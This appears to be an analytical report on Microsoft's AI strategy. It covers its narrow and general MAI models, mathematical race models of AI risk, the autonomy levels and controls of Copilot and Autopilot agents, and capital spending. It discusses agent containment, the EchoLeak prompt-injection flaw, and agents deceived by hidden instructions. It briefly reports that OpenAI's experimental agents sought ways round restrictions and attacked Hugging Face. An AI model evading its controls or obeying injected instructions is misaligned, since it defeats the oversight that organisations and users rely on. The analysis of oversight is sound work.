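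Exame reports that in July Nadella told investors MAI-Code-1-Flash was about as good as GPT-5.6 at the most common tasks in Excel, and much cheaper. A model that is good enough for those tasks could save Microsoft a lot of money, even if it fell well short of Suleyman's target.

### How narrow the models are

Some of Microsoft's models fit Suleyman's preference for narrow systems well, but the largest ones do not.

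| Model | Range of subjects | Built to act as an agent? |
|---|---|---|
| MAI-1-preview | General | No, mainly a chatbot model |
| MAI-Thinking-1 | General | Partly: it can use tools and edit code |
| MAI-Base-2 | General | Not before post-training |
| MAI-Code-1-Flash, Code 2 and Code 2 Flash | Programming | Yes |
| MAI Work Flash | Office tasks | Not clear from the announcement |
| MAI Cyber 2 Flash | Finding and fixing security flaws | Partly |
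| Image, speech and transcription models | One type of media | Mostly no |

Microsoft competes best with its narrow models. In June, MAI-Image-2.5 ranked second for image editing on Arena, where users vote on the results. Gerke (2026), in *Frontalangriff auf OpenAI und Anthropic*, reports Microsoft's claim that the model's successor, MAI Image 2.7, came first in Artificial Analysis's ranking. These results support Suleyman's view that specialised systems can be excellent. But an image editor was never likely to escape human control, so its success is little evidence that narrowness would make a powerful system safe.

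MAI-Thinking-1 is general by design. Microsoft AI trained specialist models and then merged them, rather than keeping the system within one domain. The tasks it gave to human raters included brainstorming, personal support and role-play, and it hopes that the model's reasoning will "generalize to other domains over time". Most MAI models are narrow, so Suleyman could say that he has kept his commitment that systems will *tend* to be narrow, but Microsoft's biggest investments in training have gone into general models.

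Microsoft adapted its programming model Code 2 Flash into MAI Work Flash, which handles tasks in Excel, Word, PowerPoint and Teams, so the limit to programming came from the tuning and the product. AI research also consists largely of writing and running code, so a model that only programs could still be a large step towards the self-improvement that Suleyman worries about. Under Microsoft's own safety framework, expert-level coding is enough for a high autonomy rating.

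His reason for preferring narrow systems has also changed. His 2025 essay said they were easier to contain. At Ignite, he told Reuters that building for separate domains kept costs low while Microsoft matched its rivals (*Microsoft unveils AI models for coding, cybersecurity as it takes on Anthropic*, The Korea Times, 2026). He also said that preventing harmful actions was his top priority, and both reasons may be sincere. But if general models became cheaper than narrow ones, safety would be his only remaining reason to prefer narrow ones.

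The planned health model fits the doctrine better. Microsoft AI is developing it with the Mayo Clinic, an American hospital group that will use it in its own hospitals. Suleyman calls it a "frontier model for health", so it should be a fairer test than MAI-DxO of whether Microsoft can build something both narrow and superhuman. This depends on the model itself being narrow, and not just the product around it.

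## Whether another developer makes the race more dangerous

A new developer can make AI more dangerous if other developers respond by cutting corners, whether or not it sees itself as racing them. Suleyman rejects the idea that Microsoft is in a race, and told Axios that people should see his team's work as "a wider and deeply human endeavor". In one influential mathematical model of AI races, a developer that stays in third place or lower adds no danger, provided that everyone knows how capable everyone else is. If that is roughly right, Microsoft has so far affected the race more by funding and hosting leading developers than by training its own models.

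### The race model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

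A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't mind who wins, while one with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that all the teams know each other's capabilities, and that the leader is ahead of the second team by a gap of Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the second team can win only by choosing a safety level below s − Δ. It has two options:

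- Overtake the leader, which is worth just under s − Δ.
- Let the leader win, which is worth (1 − e) × s.

The second team will overtake if s − Δ is greater than (1 − e) × s, which simplifies to s > Δ/e. The leader can therefore choose a safety level of at most Δ/e without being overtaken. If the gap Δ is at least e, the leader can choose complete safety.

For example, suppose the leader's capability is 0.7, the second team's is 0.5 and enmity is 0.5. The highest safety the leader can choose without giving the second team a reason to overtake it is 0.2/0.5 = 0.4, which means a 60% chance of disaster. If the leader chose 0.6 instead, its score would fall to 0.1. The second team could then win with safety just under 0.4, which would be worth almost 0.4 to it, compared with 0.3 if it let the leader win. With enmity of 1, the leader's limit would be 0.2, and the chance of disaster would be 80%.

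The model is useful mainly for working out which changes make a race more or less dangerous. Its percentages are not forecasts, because nobody has measured capability or enmity on these scales for any real company.

### From four teams to five

Armstrong and colleagues draw each team's capability at random, with all values between 0 and a maximum, µ, equally likely. A high µ means that skill matters much more than risk-taking. If µ is 1 and there are n teams, their capabilities divide the line from 0 to 1 into n + 1 stretches of equal average length, so the expected gap between the top two is 1/(n + 1). With enmity of 1, the leader's safety equals the gap, and the expected risk of disaster is:

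1 − 1/(n + 1) = n/(n + 1)

The risk is 0.80 with four teams and about 0.83 with five, so the fifth team adds about three percentage points. The increase is small partly because four bitter rivals already take so few safety precautions. If enmity is 0.5 instead, adding a fifth team raises the risk from 0.61 to 0.67, which is about twice as large an increase.

The three-point figure is also an average over very different cases. A fifth team with a random capability has a 40% chance of ranking in the top two. If it doesn't, the gap between the top two stays the same, and so does the risk. The table shows how different entrants would affect a race where the top two teams have capabilities of 0.7 and 0.5 and enmity is 1.

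| Entrant's capability | New top two | Safety the leader can afford | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| No entrant | 0.7 and 0.5 | 0.2 | 80% |
| 0.4 | 0.7 and 0.5 | 0.2 | 80% |
| 0.6 | 0.7 and 0.6 | 0.1 | 90% |
| 0.8 | 0.8 and 0.7 | 0.1 | 90% |
| 1.0 | 1.0 and 0.7 | 0.3 | 70% |

An entrant can make the race safer if it gets far enough ahead. This gives some support to the argument that responsible companies should lead, although the leader in this model is careful because it has a big lead, not because it is more responsible than the others.

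### When developers know less about each other

If each team knows only its own capability, even a weak entrant can make the race more dangerous. With µ and e both equal to 1, a team with capability c chooses a safety level of c/n, where n is the number of teams. A leader with a capability of 0.7 would choose 0.175 in a race of four and 0.14 in a race of five. The leader takes more risk because one more team might be close behind, and it can't tell that the new team is weak. The average risk is again 0.80 with four teams and 0.83 with five.

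If teams don't know even their own capabilities, each chooses a safety level of 1/n, where n is the number of teams, so a fifth team raises the risk from 0.75 to 0.80. But Armstrong and colleagues found that extra teams can reduce the risk when each team knows only its own capabilities and skill matters a lot. In that case, only weak teams cut corners on safety, and a weak team is less likely to win against more competitors.

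The full-information version seems closest to reality for Microsoft's existing models, because Microsoft publishes test scores and rivals can try the models. Rivals know much less about what Microsoft will release next year. A rival deciding how long to test its own model might respond to what it fears Microsoft could build, even if Microsoft turns out to be well behind.

### How Microsoft could add to the danger

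Microsoft's general-purpose model was roughly six to ten months behind the frontier in June 2026, so the company was probably outside the top two and may not have changed the leader's behaviour. But Suleyman wants to reach the frontier, and a company that catches up gradually will spend some time just behind the leader, one of the most dangerous positions for an entrant in this model of the race.

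Microsoft also competes for researchers and chips. It has hired from several of the leading developers, and Suleyman told Axios in November 2025 that he was "definitely expanding the team" and wanted people with more fundamental research skills. Its training runs use chips it could otherwise rent to OpenAI or Anthropic. This may not make the race more dangerous, because taking people and chips from the leaders could slow them down.

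*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) suggests how another developer might make the race more dangerous. In its model, firms divide scarce resources, such as chips and researchers, between speed and safety. Splitting the same resources among more firms shifts some of them from safety to speed, which raises the total risk. On this view, when Microsoft hires someone from Anthropic, the move itself matters less than whether that person would have spent more time on safety at Anthropic.

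The most convincing argument for harm is about coordination, because it applies even if Microsoft isn't in the top two. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) makes the general point that a coordinated pause gets harder as more organisations become capable of frontier development. If the leaders stopped, a developer six to ten months behind could overtake them within a year, and they would know this when deciding whether to stop.

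*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) lists the six companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026: Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Microsoft is not among them. The accord is voluntary and does not limit how fast anyone develops AI, so Microsoft's absence probably makes little difference to the speed of the race, but its absence from an agreement to slow down would make a large difference.

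Microsoft's old contract with OpenAI had made coordination a little easier by keeping one of the richest possible entrants out of AGI work. The contract also gave Microsoft access to OpenAI's technology. *The IAEA Solution*, which models technology races, describes a similar arrangement in which a laggard agrees not to pursue one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return.

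### Racing by proxy

Microsoft's defenders can reply that the company was already in the race as OpenAI's funder and host. The superintelligence team changed Microsoft's role without adding a new company to the race.

Twelve days after announcing that team, Microsoft began backing a second leading developer. On 18 November 2025, Anthropic (2025) announced that it would buy $30 billion of computing capacity from Azure and contract for up to one gigawatt more. Constellation Research's *Anthropic, Microsoft Azure, Nvidia ink $30 billion compute pact* reports that Microsoft could invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic, and Nvidia up to $10 billion. Microsoft also began offering three of Anthropic's Claude models through Foundry, its service for businesses that build on AI models. Anthropic's Azure commitment was at least six times Microsoft's possible investment, so Microsoft was gaining a very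 large customer as well as a stake.

This history is a reasonable defence of the superintelligence team but a poor one of Microsoft. In the race model, a backer that lifts the second team from 0.5 to 0.6 does as much harm as a new developer that enters at 0.6. Either way, the gap falls from 0.2 to 0.1 and the leader has to halve its safety. Backing only the leader would have the opposite effect. Microsoft backs two developers near the front, so it is hard to say whether it has widened or narrowed the gap between them.

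A backer's influence also depends on what would have happened without it. Anthropic would probably have stayed near the frontier without Microsoft, because it had other sources of computing power, including a $50 billion plan with the infrastructure company Fluidstack that Constellation Research mentions. OpenAI depended on Microsoft much more in its early years, and Microsoft's money and data centres probably helped it advance significantly faster.

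One safety benefit of owning part of a competitor is that the owner has less reason to fear losing. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) uses the race model to study a similar effect. Under a windfall clause, developers promise to give away part of any enormous profits from AI. If the winner gives half its prize to causes that all the teams value as much as their own profits, enmity falls by half. With a gap of 0.2 and an original enmity of 1, the leader could then raise safety from 0.2 to 0.4.

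Microsoft's stake in OpenAI, which was 24% in September 2026, would make the race safer only if OpenAI led and Microsoft was second. In that case, the stake might reduce Microsoft's enmity from 1 to 0.76. With the same gap of 0.2, OpenAI could then maintain safety of about 0.26, because Microsoft would lose less if OpenAI won. If Microsoft led and OpenAI was second, there would be no such benefit, since nothing in their published agreements gives OpenAI a comparable share of Microsoft's success.

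### What changes when luck matters

In the original model, the team with the highest score always wins, and only the winner can cause a disaster. The result that a third-placed developer changes nothing depends on both assumptions.

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, relax them in a model with two states. They add luck by multiplying the leader's odds of winning by a factor that grows with its lead:

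odds in the leader's favour = exp(m × lead in score)

The number m measures how decisive a lead is. If m is 5, a team that scores 0.2 below its rival still wins about 27% of the time. Under these rules, a leader facing several weaker teams would have some reason to worry about all of them.

Emery-Xu and colleagues also found that a race gets more dangerous as the loser's influence on safety grows. Assuming that losers can affect safety fits AI better than the original assumption does. The experimental OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face did damage even though OpenAI had not won the race. A developer in fifth place could have a similar accident, so Microsoft's lag offers little reassurance about the risks from its own models.

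The two models also differ on whether openness helps. Armstrong and colleagues found that the danger is lowest when nobody knows anyone's capability, which would count against Suleyman's proposal that developers disclose how capable their models are. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that public information is less risky than private information unless small leads decide the race. Teams that discover they are far apart compete less. The later result is more relevant to AI companies, which already know roughly how good their own models are.

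### Whether a laggard is more dangerous than a close rival

Armstrong and colleagues' model implies that a close race is the most dangerous kind. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, reaches a different conclusion. It models two states that learn more about a risky technology over time and can either use it now or wait until they understand it better. If the states are very hostile and the one behind is fairly capable, the one behind may gamble on an unsafe version because it has no other way to win. In that case, the risk falls when it catches up. The state behind has less reason to gamble if it is too far behind to gain much or if it is less hostile.

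*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) supports the same conclusion. The researchers matched people in anonymous pairs and asked each to run a company in a technology race. In every round, players chose to develop their technology safely or unsafely, and the player with the most development steps at the end won. Falling behind made players more likely to choose the unsafe option. A game lasting about ten rounds is weak evidence about a company with lawyers, safety staff and a reputation to lose, but it does suggest that falling behind creates a real temptation to neglect safety.

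Microsoft is clearly capable, but it is behind the leading developers. It is probably not desperate to catch up, because it owns part of OpenAI and can sell OpenAI's models. These interests are a better reason to expect caution than Microsoft's place in the rankings.

### Whether firms would slow down by themselves

In Gan's model, each laboratory decides how much of its computing power to spend on making its models more capable, and has two incentives to move too fast. It gets the full benefit of arriving earlier but counts only its own share of the extra danger, and arriving earlier improves its chance of winning a commercial prize. A new laboratory strengthens both incentives.

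With two laboratories, each accepts another month of delay only if it reduces the cumulative hazard by at least 5.0 percentage points. The required reduction rises to 8.3 points with three laboratories and 10.6 with four. The table compares the risks with those in Armstrong and colleagues' full-information model when µ and e are both 1.

| Number of developers | Risk in Armstrong and colleagues' model | Risk in Gan's model |
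|---|---|---|
| 2 | 67% | 53% |
| 3 | 75% | 75% |
| 4 | 80% | 81% |
| 5 | 83% | 81% |

The figures are close partly by chance, because Gan chose the settings so that three laboratories would face a 75% risk. They differ at the bottom of the table because four of Gan's laboratories are already racing as fast as the model allows, so a fifth adds no risk. In another version of Gan's model, each new laboratory adds a fixed amount of danger of its own. Laboratories may then slow down as others join, but the total risk still rises in every case Gan calculates.

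*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) shows that a race is not inevitable. In the paper's model, two firms can speed up or pause at any time while safety research advances steadily. The danger depends on how far the most capable AI is ahead of safety. If the potential danger is low, both firms race. If it is high enough, the racing equilibrium disappears and the leader pauses to let safety catch up, purely to protect its own profits. In between, either outcome is possible.

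In the pacing equilibrium, a firm that is behind still develops as fast as it can, and this adds no risk until it reaches the front. Microsoft could therefore work hard to catch up without making the race more dangerous for now. But pacing is harder to sustain when firms can hide their progress, because one could build a large lead before the other noticed. This is another reason to value the disclosures Suleyman has called for.

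A cautious developer might also persuade others to slow down. According to the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, an account of work by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, rivals should become more cautious when a developer credibly commits to caution. Gan's results are less encouraging, with the risk falling only from 75% to 57% when one of three laboratories almost stops its capability research. It would fall to 6% if all three did.

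Microsoft would probably achieve less than Gan's example suggests, because all the laboratories in that model start from equal positions. The leading laboratories have little reason to slow down when a company behind them does. They might also doubt Microsoft's commitment to pause, since Microsoft itself decides when a risk is serious enough.

### Why hyperscalers fit these models badly

These models mostly describe separate competitors that want to win. Microsoft also rents computing power to some of its competitors and sells their models, so it can make a lot of money even if it loses the race. Gan leaves customer revenue out of the laboratories' payoffs. Including it would probably make Microsoft look less eager to race than a start-up with only its own models to sell. But Nadella's fear of becoming the next IBM suggests that income from supplying the winner would not fully satisfy him.

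The models also leave out competition for computing power. In Gan's model, adding a laboratory takes none away from the others. Microsoft has to divide its data centres among its own researchers, OpenAI, Anthropic and ordinary customers, so a bigger training run for Microsoft AI could mean a smaller one for somebody else. In that case, its entry would speed up the race less than the models imply.

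Armstrong and colleagues' model also fits poorly because its teams choose a safety level only once. *To regulate or not* (2019) divides the race into many steps, and at each one a developer can act safely at some cost or ignore safety procedures and move faster. This is closer to the situation of a company that releases new AI models every few months and can change its approach to safety each time. However, the risk in the 2019 model falls only on the developer that acts unsafely, which describes a product failure reasonably well but not a loss of control that harms everyone.

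Finally, the number of teams is hard to determine. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of the AI supply chain, reports that a dozen suppliers shared the market on one platform for using AI models, and the largest had 19%. With 20 teams instead of four, Armstrong and colleagues' formula gives a risk of about 95%, and one more team adds only 0.2 percentage points. Cloud computing is much more concentrated, with three hyperscalers holding a combined share of 63%, according to the same study. Microsoft is easier to replace as a developer than as a host, so its decisions about whose models to train and run in its data centres may affect the race more than its own models do.

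## Copilot agents and the promise of limited autonomy

Suleyman promises AI with limited autonomy, while Microsoft's product teams sell agents that customers can leave to work on their own. Whether the promise and the products are compatible depends on how much autonomy the agents have and who can revoke it. As of late 2026, Microsoft restricts what its agents can reach fairly tightly, but it mostly lets customers decide how long an agent works without asking anyone.

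### Five levels of autonomy

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which a developer has designed an agent to operate without its user's involvement. It names each level after the role left to the user.

| Level | User's role | What the agent does | How the user controls it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Helps when asked, while the user plans the work | Directs everything |
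| 2 | Collaborator | Shares the planning and the work | Can take over any part |
| 3 | Consultant | Leads the work and asks for advice | Can pause it and request changes |
| 4 | Approver | Works alone until it gets stuck or needs a sign-off | Approves or rejects |
| 5 | Observer | Makes every decision | Can read the logs and switch it off |

Suppose someone wants a report on how generative AI has affected the American economy. A level 1 agent suggests search terms while the user does the research. A level 3 agent proposes a plan, revises it on request and checks its sources with the user as it works. A level 5 agent delivers the finished report.

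Feng and colleagues argue that developers choose an agent's level of autonomy. A very capable agent can still have little autonomy if it has to consult its user before every step. They also separate autonomy from what they call agency, which depends on the agent's tools. An agent that can only use a calculator might run all day unsupervised without being able to do much harm. A proper description of an agent therefore includes who sets its goal, how many steps it takes unsupervised, who can stop it, and what tools and permissions it has.

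*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) likewise separates an agent's permission to act from its independence. At the top of the paper's scale, an agent can delegate some of its authority to other agents, which makes it harder to work out who is responsible for what the agents do.

An agent that chases suppliers for three weeks because its user told it to is doing delegated work, however little supervision it gets. An agent becomes self-directed when it adopts goals nobody gave it or obtains access nobody approved. The boundary is blurry, because someone who tells an agent to "keep this project on schedule" leaves it to choose many smaller goals. But Suleyman's "anti-goal" clearly involves self-direction. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a review of how researchers classify these systems, finds that fully autonomous agents are not yet in operation.

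### How independent Microsoft's agents are

Feng and colleagues published their scale in June 2025 and used Microsoft Copilot as an example of level 1. Microsoft had announced autonomous agent capabilities in October 2024 and already let customers build more independent agents, but the Copilot most people knew waited for instructions.

Copilot Cowork takes a user's description of a task, breaks it into steps and carries them out, for instance by sending emails, writing documents and booking meetings. Microsoft's *Copilot Cowork common questions* estimates that a task takes minutes to hours, compared with seconds to minutes for a request to Copilot Chat. Users can also schedule tasks to repeat, such as preparing a briefing every morning.

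In June 2026, Microsoft (2026) introduced always-on agents called Autopilots, which don't need a prompt each time they act. The first was Microsoft Scout, an experimental assistant. Omar Shahine, who runs Scout, explained the appeal in Business Chief's *Microsoft Announces Scout, an Always-On AI Agent for Teams* (2026): "they're working when you're not working."

A product called Autopilot followed on 17 November. Mynavi News' *Microsoft、指示を待たずに仕事を進めるAI「Autopilot」 仕組みと利用条件は？* (2026) reports that it handles work lasting days or weeks. In one of Microsoft's examples, it runs a supplier review by planning backwards from the deadline, preparing the meetings and asking colleagues for updates. They can also send it requests in a group chat. For now, only some American customers in an early-access programme can use it.

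Feng and colleagues classified only the original Copilot. The other levels below are estimates based on how the products work.

| Product | What it does | Approximate level |
|---|---|---|
| Copilot Chat | Answers questions and drafts text on request | 1 |
| Copilot in Windows | Finds, moves and renames files on command | 1 to 2 |
| Cowork, for work or personal accounts | Completes tasks with many steps and asks before sensitive actions | 3 to 4 |
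| GitHub Copilot's coding agent | Writes code changes and submits them for a developer to review | 3 to 4 |
| Copilot Studio | Lets customers build their own agents | Depends on the customer |
| Autopilot | Pursues a user's goals for days or weeks | 4 |

Autopilot falls short of level 5 because its user can still change its instructions and require it to ask permission. If the user never requires it to ask, though, it operates close to level 5 in practice.

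The file commands in Windows work only on computers with a chip for running AI models locally, according to Dinheiro Vivo's *Copilot ganha ‘mãos’ no Windows e Microsoft aperta controlo financeiro* (2026). Windows also has isolation containers, which keep agents out of parts of the operating system they should not access.

These products rely mostly on other companies' models. Anthropic's Claude models handle most of Cowork's reasoning, writing and tool use, according to Microsoft's FAQ. Microsoft later added OpenAI's GPT-5.6 to Cowork and made it the preferred model for Microsoft 365 Copilot. In 2025, Microsoft also said it would offer Claude in GitHub Copilot and Copilot Studio, according to Directions on Microsoft (2025), a firm that advises Microsoft's customers. Microsoft's own model, MAI Work Flash, handles some office tasks.

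The Humanist AI Code of Conduct's rule about accepting shutdown applies only to MAI models. When a Copilot agent runs on Claude or GPT-5.6, the model's developer has decided how it should respond to an order to stop. Microsoft therefore has to build any limits it wants to guarantee into the product.

Microsoft said at its Ignite conference in November that customers had more than 50 million agents in Agent 365, its system for managing them, according to Infobae's *El plan de Microsoft ya suma 50 millones de agentes IA* (2026). This is the company's own count of registered agents, and many of them may be idle or very simple. Nex Panamá's *Microsoft celebra Ignite 2026 e impulsa el «ecosistema frontera»* (2026) reports that Volkswagen is giving Copilot to more than 330,000 employees, but this figure doesn't show how many of them will let an agent work alone.

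### Filing an expense claim

Suppose an employee comes back from a business trip and wants Autopilot to find the receipts in her email and file an expense claim. Assume that her employer has connected it to the expenses system. The controls would work roughly like this:

1. **Setup.** An administrator turns Autopilot on, arranges the billing and can cap how much each employee spends. When the employee creates her agent, it reads the last 30 days of the emails, meetings, chats and files that she has access to. It does not send or change anything at this stage.
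2. **Identity.** The agent gets its own account in Entra, Microsoft's system for managing identities, and a named person is responsible for it. (Cowork acts through the employee's account instead.)
3. **Permissions.** The administrator limits what the agent can reach. This task needs her email and the expenses system, but not the payroll.
4. **Reading.** The agent looks for receipts. Anyone can send the employee an email, so this step exposes it to text written by strangers. Microsoft uses its security product Defender to look for malicious behaviour by agents and block it.
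5. **Approval.** The agent fills in the claim. If the employee has told it to check with her before submitting anything, it stops and waits.
6. **Logging.** Microsoft's systems record what the agent did under the agent's own name, so that a security team can tell its actions from hers.
7. **Shutdown.** The administrator can cut off the agent's access at any time. Autopilot also stops working when it reaches its spending limit.

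Approval is stricter in Cowork. Before Cowork sends an email or posts a message, it shows the user a preview, with a risk rating if the risk is medium or high. The user can allow the action once, cancel it, or choose "Don't ask again", which allows similar actions for the rest of that conversation. The user can also pause Cowork immediately or after the current step.

None of this would undo an email the agent had already sent. A false expense claim is easier to catch, because a manager normally has to approve it before the company pays. That check works well because the agent has no part in it. Other uses of agents may leave less time to catch a mistake. Nex Panamá reports that Microsoft and the American bank BNY have completed what they describe as the first trade in US government bonds by AI agents.

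Agent 365 brings these controls together for a whole organisation. It keeps a register of agents, shows administrators what each one is doing, and lets them quarantine unauthorised agents. According to Simform, a software consultancy, any Entra customer can give agents identities, but must buy an Agent 365 licence to set the conditions under which an agent may sign in. Microsoft therefore makes money from selling both agents and the means to control them.

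The Responsible AI Standard is meant to ensure that Microsoft's products have suitable controls. Microsoft has revised it to set separate requirements for models, the platforms that run them and finished applications, since an agent can go wrong at any of these layers. Some requirements apply to everything, and riskier uses must meet extra ones. A central process checks before release that staff have dealt with the risks.

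The revised Standard also has a chapter for deployers, which tells Microsoft's staff to assess other companies' AI applications before using them, monitor them afterwards and respond to incidents. Customers would benefit from doing the same, but a customer that gives an agent too much access or never looks at its logs is not breaking the Standard.

### Warnings and failures

Microsoft's guide to Cowork for personal accounts warns that Copilot may make mistakes, misread instructions or "be deceived by malicious hidden instructions". It says users are responsible for what Copilot does on their behalf and tells them to watch it closely when it handles payments or personal information. That advice is hard to reconcile with the needs of people who use an agent because they don't want to watch the work.

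Microsoft's *Application card* for the workplace version of Cowork also says that Cowork might misunderstand a vague request or fail to finish a complicated one. Microsoft does not intend it for legal filings, medical decisions or financial transactions that skip normal approval. Microsoft tested whether attackers could get Cowork to email the wrong people, act without approval or exceed its permissions. The card explains what good and bad results would look like but gives no failure rates.

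Simpler versions of Copilot have already had failures. In June 2025, the security company Aim Security disclosed a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that it named EchoLeak. An attacker could have used it to obtain a company's data by sending an email, even if the recipient never clicked on anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw and said it had not affected any customers. In early 2026, Microsoft confirmed that a bug had let Copilot Chat summarise emails marked confidential, despite company policies meant to prevent this.

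The confidential emails are the more worrying case for Microsoft's approach because the model did nothing unusual. The rules around it failed, and they are supposed to work however the model behaves. Both problems involved a Copilot that mainly read and wrote text. Similar flaws would be more dangerous in an agent that can spend weeks sending messages and changing files.

People can weaken the controls too. Feng and colleagues worry that users of level 4 agents will stop paying attention and approve whatever appears on the screen. The "Don't ask again" option makes this easier, although Microsoft cancels the permission when the conversation ends. Simform also warns that when an agent's named owner leaves a company, the agent can keep running under that person's name unless the company has a process for transferring ownership.

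### Is this what containment looks like?

Nadella made the best case for managed agents in October 2026, in a post on X about how companies should control advanced AI. Mint's *Most trustworthy AI system demands least inherent model trust* quotes him as saying that companies should set aside "the hard problem of alignment" and start with an engineering approach to containment. He wanted companies to keep the controls on a model's access and actions outside the model, where it cannot tamper with them. Security engineers have applied the same principle to ordinary programs since the 1970s.

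Microsoft's CEO compared models to employees who might make mistakes or come under an attacker's influence. Companies already manage this risk by limiting staff's permissions and recording what they do, so they can treat an agent in much the same way. He also argued that an authorised person must always be able to stop a model mid-task, according to Financial Express' *'Insider risks': Microsoft CEO demands kill switch mechanism for advanced AI models*.

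This is close to Suleyman's view that containment comes first, and it is good evidence that the idea has spread beyond his division. But Suleyman treats a failure of containment as a reason to stop building, while Nadella treats containment as a way to use models that nobody fully trusts, which makes agents easier to sell. In the Ignite speech where he announced Autopilot, Nadella said that alignment was elusive and that people could not, by definition, trust such a powerful technology, according to TecnoAndroid's *Copilot integra Word, Excel e PowerPoint e lancia Autopilot*.

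Cowork meets Nadella's standard only in part. Its permissions are outside the model, since it can't open a file that its user can't open. But its content filters are themselves AI systems, and some of its safety depends on written instructions that the model might not follow. Nadella warned against this kind of arrangement, in which one opaque model checks another's work, and called the result "nested black boxes", according to Business Today's *Satya Nadella flags ‘black box’ AI risks*. The approval step is only as reliable as the method for deciding which actions are sensitive, and a fixed list would be a much stronger control than the model's own judgement.

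Critics can point out that most of these controls restrict what an agent can access, whereas Suleyman promised "real restrictions on autonomy". Autopilot could have no access to the payroll and still work for three weeks without asking anyone. Microsoft requires an identity, an owner and a log, but lets the user decide whether the agent needs permission for important steps. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), which uses Feng and colleagues' scale to assess companies' agents, calls for stricter controls on agents with more autonomy. Microsoft does the opposite with approvals, which are standard in Cowork but optional in the more independent Autopilot.

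Microsoft also has a financial reason to make agents more independent. In 2025, Nadella expected the company to start charging per agent as well as per user, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella warns rivals about chasing low-margin AI compute*. Microsoft charges for Autopilot by the credit. It estimates that an agent that only sorts email would use 5,000 to 10,000 credits a month, and one that works all day on several jobs would use more than 40,000, according to Mynavi News. Microsoft therefore earns at least four times as much from the busier agent, and every pause for approval slows that agent down.

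On balance, managed agents are a real form of containment for ordinary office work. The user sets the goal, the agent has limited access and somebody can switch it off, so this is delegation rather than the self-direction Suleyman warns about. Suleyman's promise also concerns the systems his own division builds, so a Copilot agent running on Claude does not strictly break it. But the limit on autonomy itself is weak and has loosened quickly. Microsoft went from a level 1 Copilot to a level 4 Autopilot in about 17 months.

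It is also unclear whether controls designed for employees would contain much more capable models. Employees rarely look for ways around their employer's restrictions, but OpenAI's agents did so before they attacked Hugging Face. Computertrends' *Microsoft chce z Copilota udělat „nový operační systém pro práci“* (2026) notes that Microsoft has yet to prove how well Autopilot's safeguards prevent errors, unwanted actions and leaks.

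Microsoft could provide much of the missing evidence by publishing its own records of how often agents attempt something they are not allowed to do, how often users reject requests for approval, and how many customers turn approvals off. If users approve 99.9% of requests within a second, the approvals probably provide little oversight. Microsoft could also disclose whether it has a maximum level of autonomy that it will not exceed when better models arrive. A company that treated autonomy as a danger would sometimes keep a limit that customers wanted it to remove. The small initial release of Autopilot might reflect such caution, but companies often release unfinished software this way.

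Feng and colleagues suggest that an outside body certify the highest level at which an agent can operate. The developer would have to renew the certificate after changing the agent's model or tools. Renewal would be demanding for Cowork, which gained a new family of OpenAI models within months, but a new model might make old test results worthless. Microsoft has started an AI Transparency Initiative with the US standards agency NIST and 40 organisations to develop open standards that would let outsiders verify AI systems. If those standards include tests of whether an agent stops when told to, Autopilot would be a good product to test first.

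## Whether capital spending commits Microsoft to racing

Almost every agent that Microsoft sells runs in a data centre, and the company has to commit to data centres years before it knows what customers will want to run in them. Microsoft has to keep selling computing power, including to OpenAI and Anthropic, but very little of its spending obliges it to train frontier models of its own. The figures therefore support only part of one version of the charge against Microsoft, that it has now spent too much to slow down, whatever Suleyman promises.

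"Lock-in" can refer to money a company has already spent, payments it still owes, or its investors' expectations. Only the payments it still owes bind it legally. Racing would not recover the money Microsoft has already spent, so that money is not in itself a reason to continue. Past spending does make continuing cheaper, because a company can start another training run on chips it already owns. Investors can sell their shares or put pressure on the board, but no contract entitles them to a new model.

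### What Microsoft spends

The $115.9 billion that Arshad reports is the cash Microsoft paid for property and equipment in fiscal 2026, which ended on 30 June 2026. That was $51.4 billion more than the year before, according to Microsoft's *Form 10-K* (2026), its annual report to the US securities regulator. The $115.9 billion excludes finance leases, which accountants treat much like purchases because the tenant gets most of the asset's value. Microsoft includes these leases in its reported capital expenditure, so the table adds them to the cash payments.

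| | Fiscal 2025 | Fiscal 2026 | July to September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash paid for property and equipment | $64.5 billion | $115.9 billion | $39.4 billion |
| New finance leases | $20.5 billion | $24.6 billion | $7.4 billion |
| Total | $85.0 billion | $140.5 billion | $46.8 billion |
| Cash from operations, minus cash paid for property and equipment | $71.6 billion | $67.0 billion | $18.6 billion |

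The figures for the latest quarter come from the *Q1 FY2027 · Earnings Call Transcript* (2026). Microsoft's own total is slightly lower, at $45.2 billion, because it pays for some equipment before or after delivery. Analysts had expected $50.7 billion, according to 财联社's *微软，业绩全面超预期* (2026). Amy Hood, Microsoft's chief financial officer, said some outside suppliers had delivered capacity late.

Microsoft expects its capital spending to grow in fiscal 2027, according to the investment newsletter techstock01 (*Microsoft*). It forecast more than $50 billion for the second quarter and about $170 billion for calendar year 2026 (陆, 2026, *微软最新财报出炉*). If it spent $50 billion in each of the three remaining quarters, the total for fiscal 2027 would be about $195 billion.

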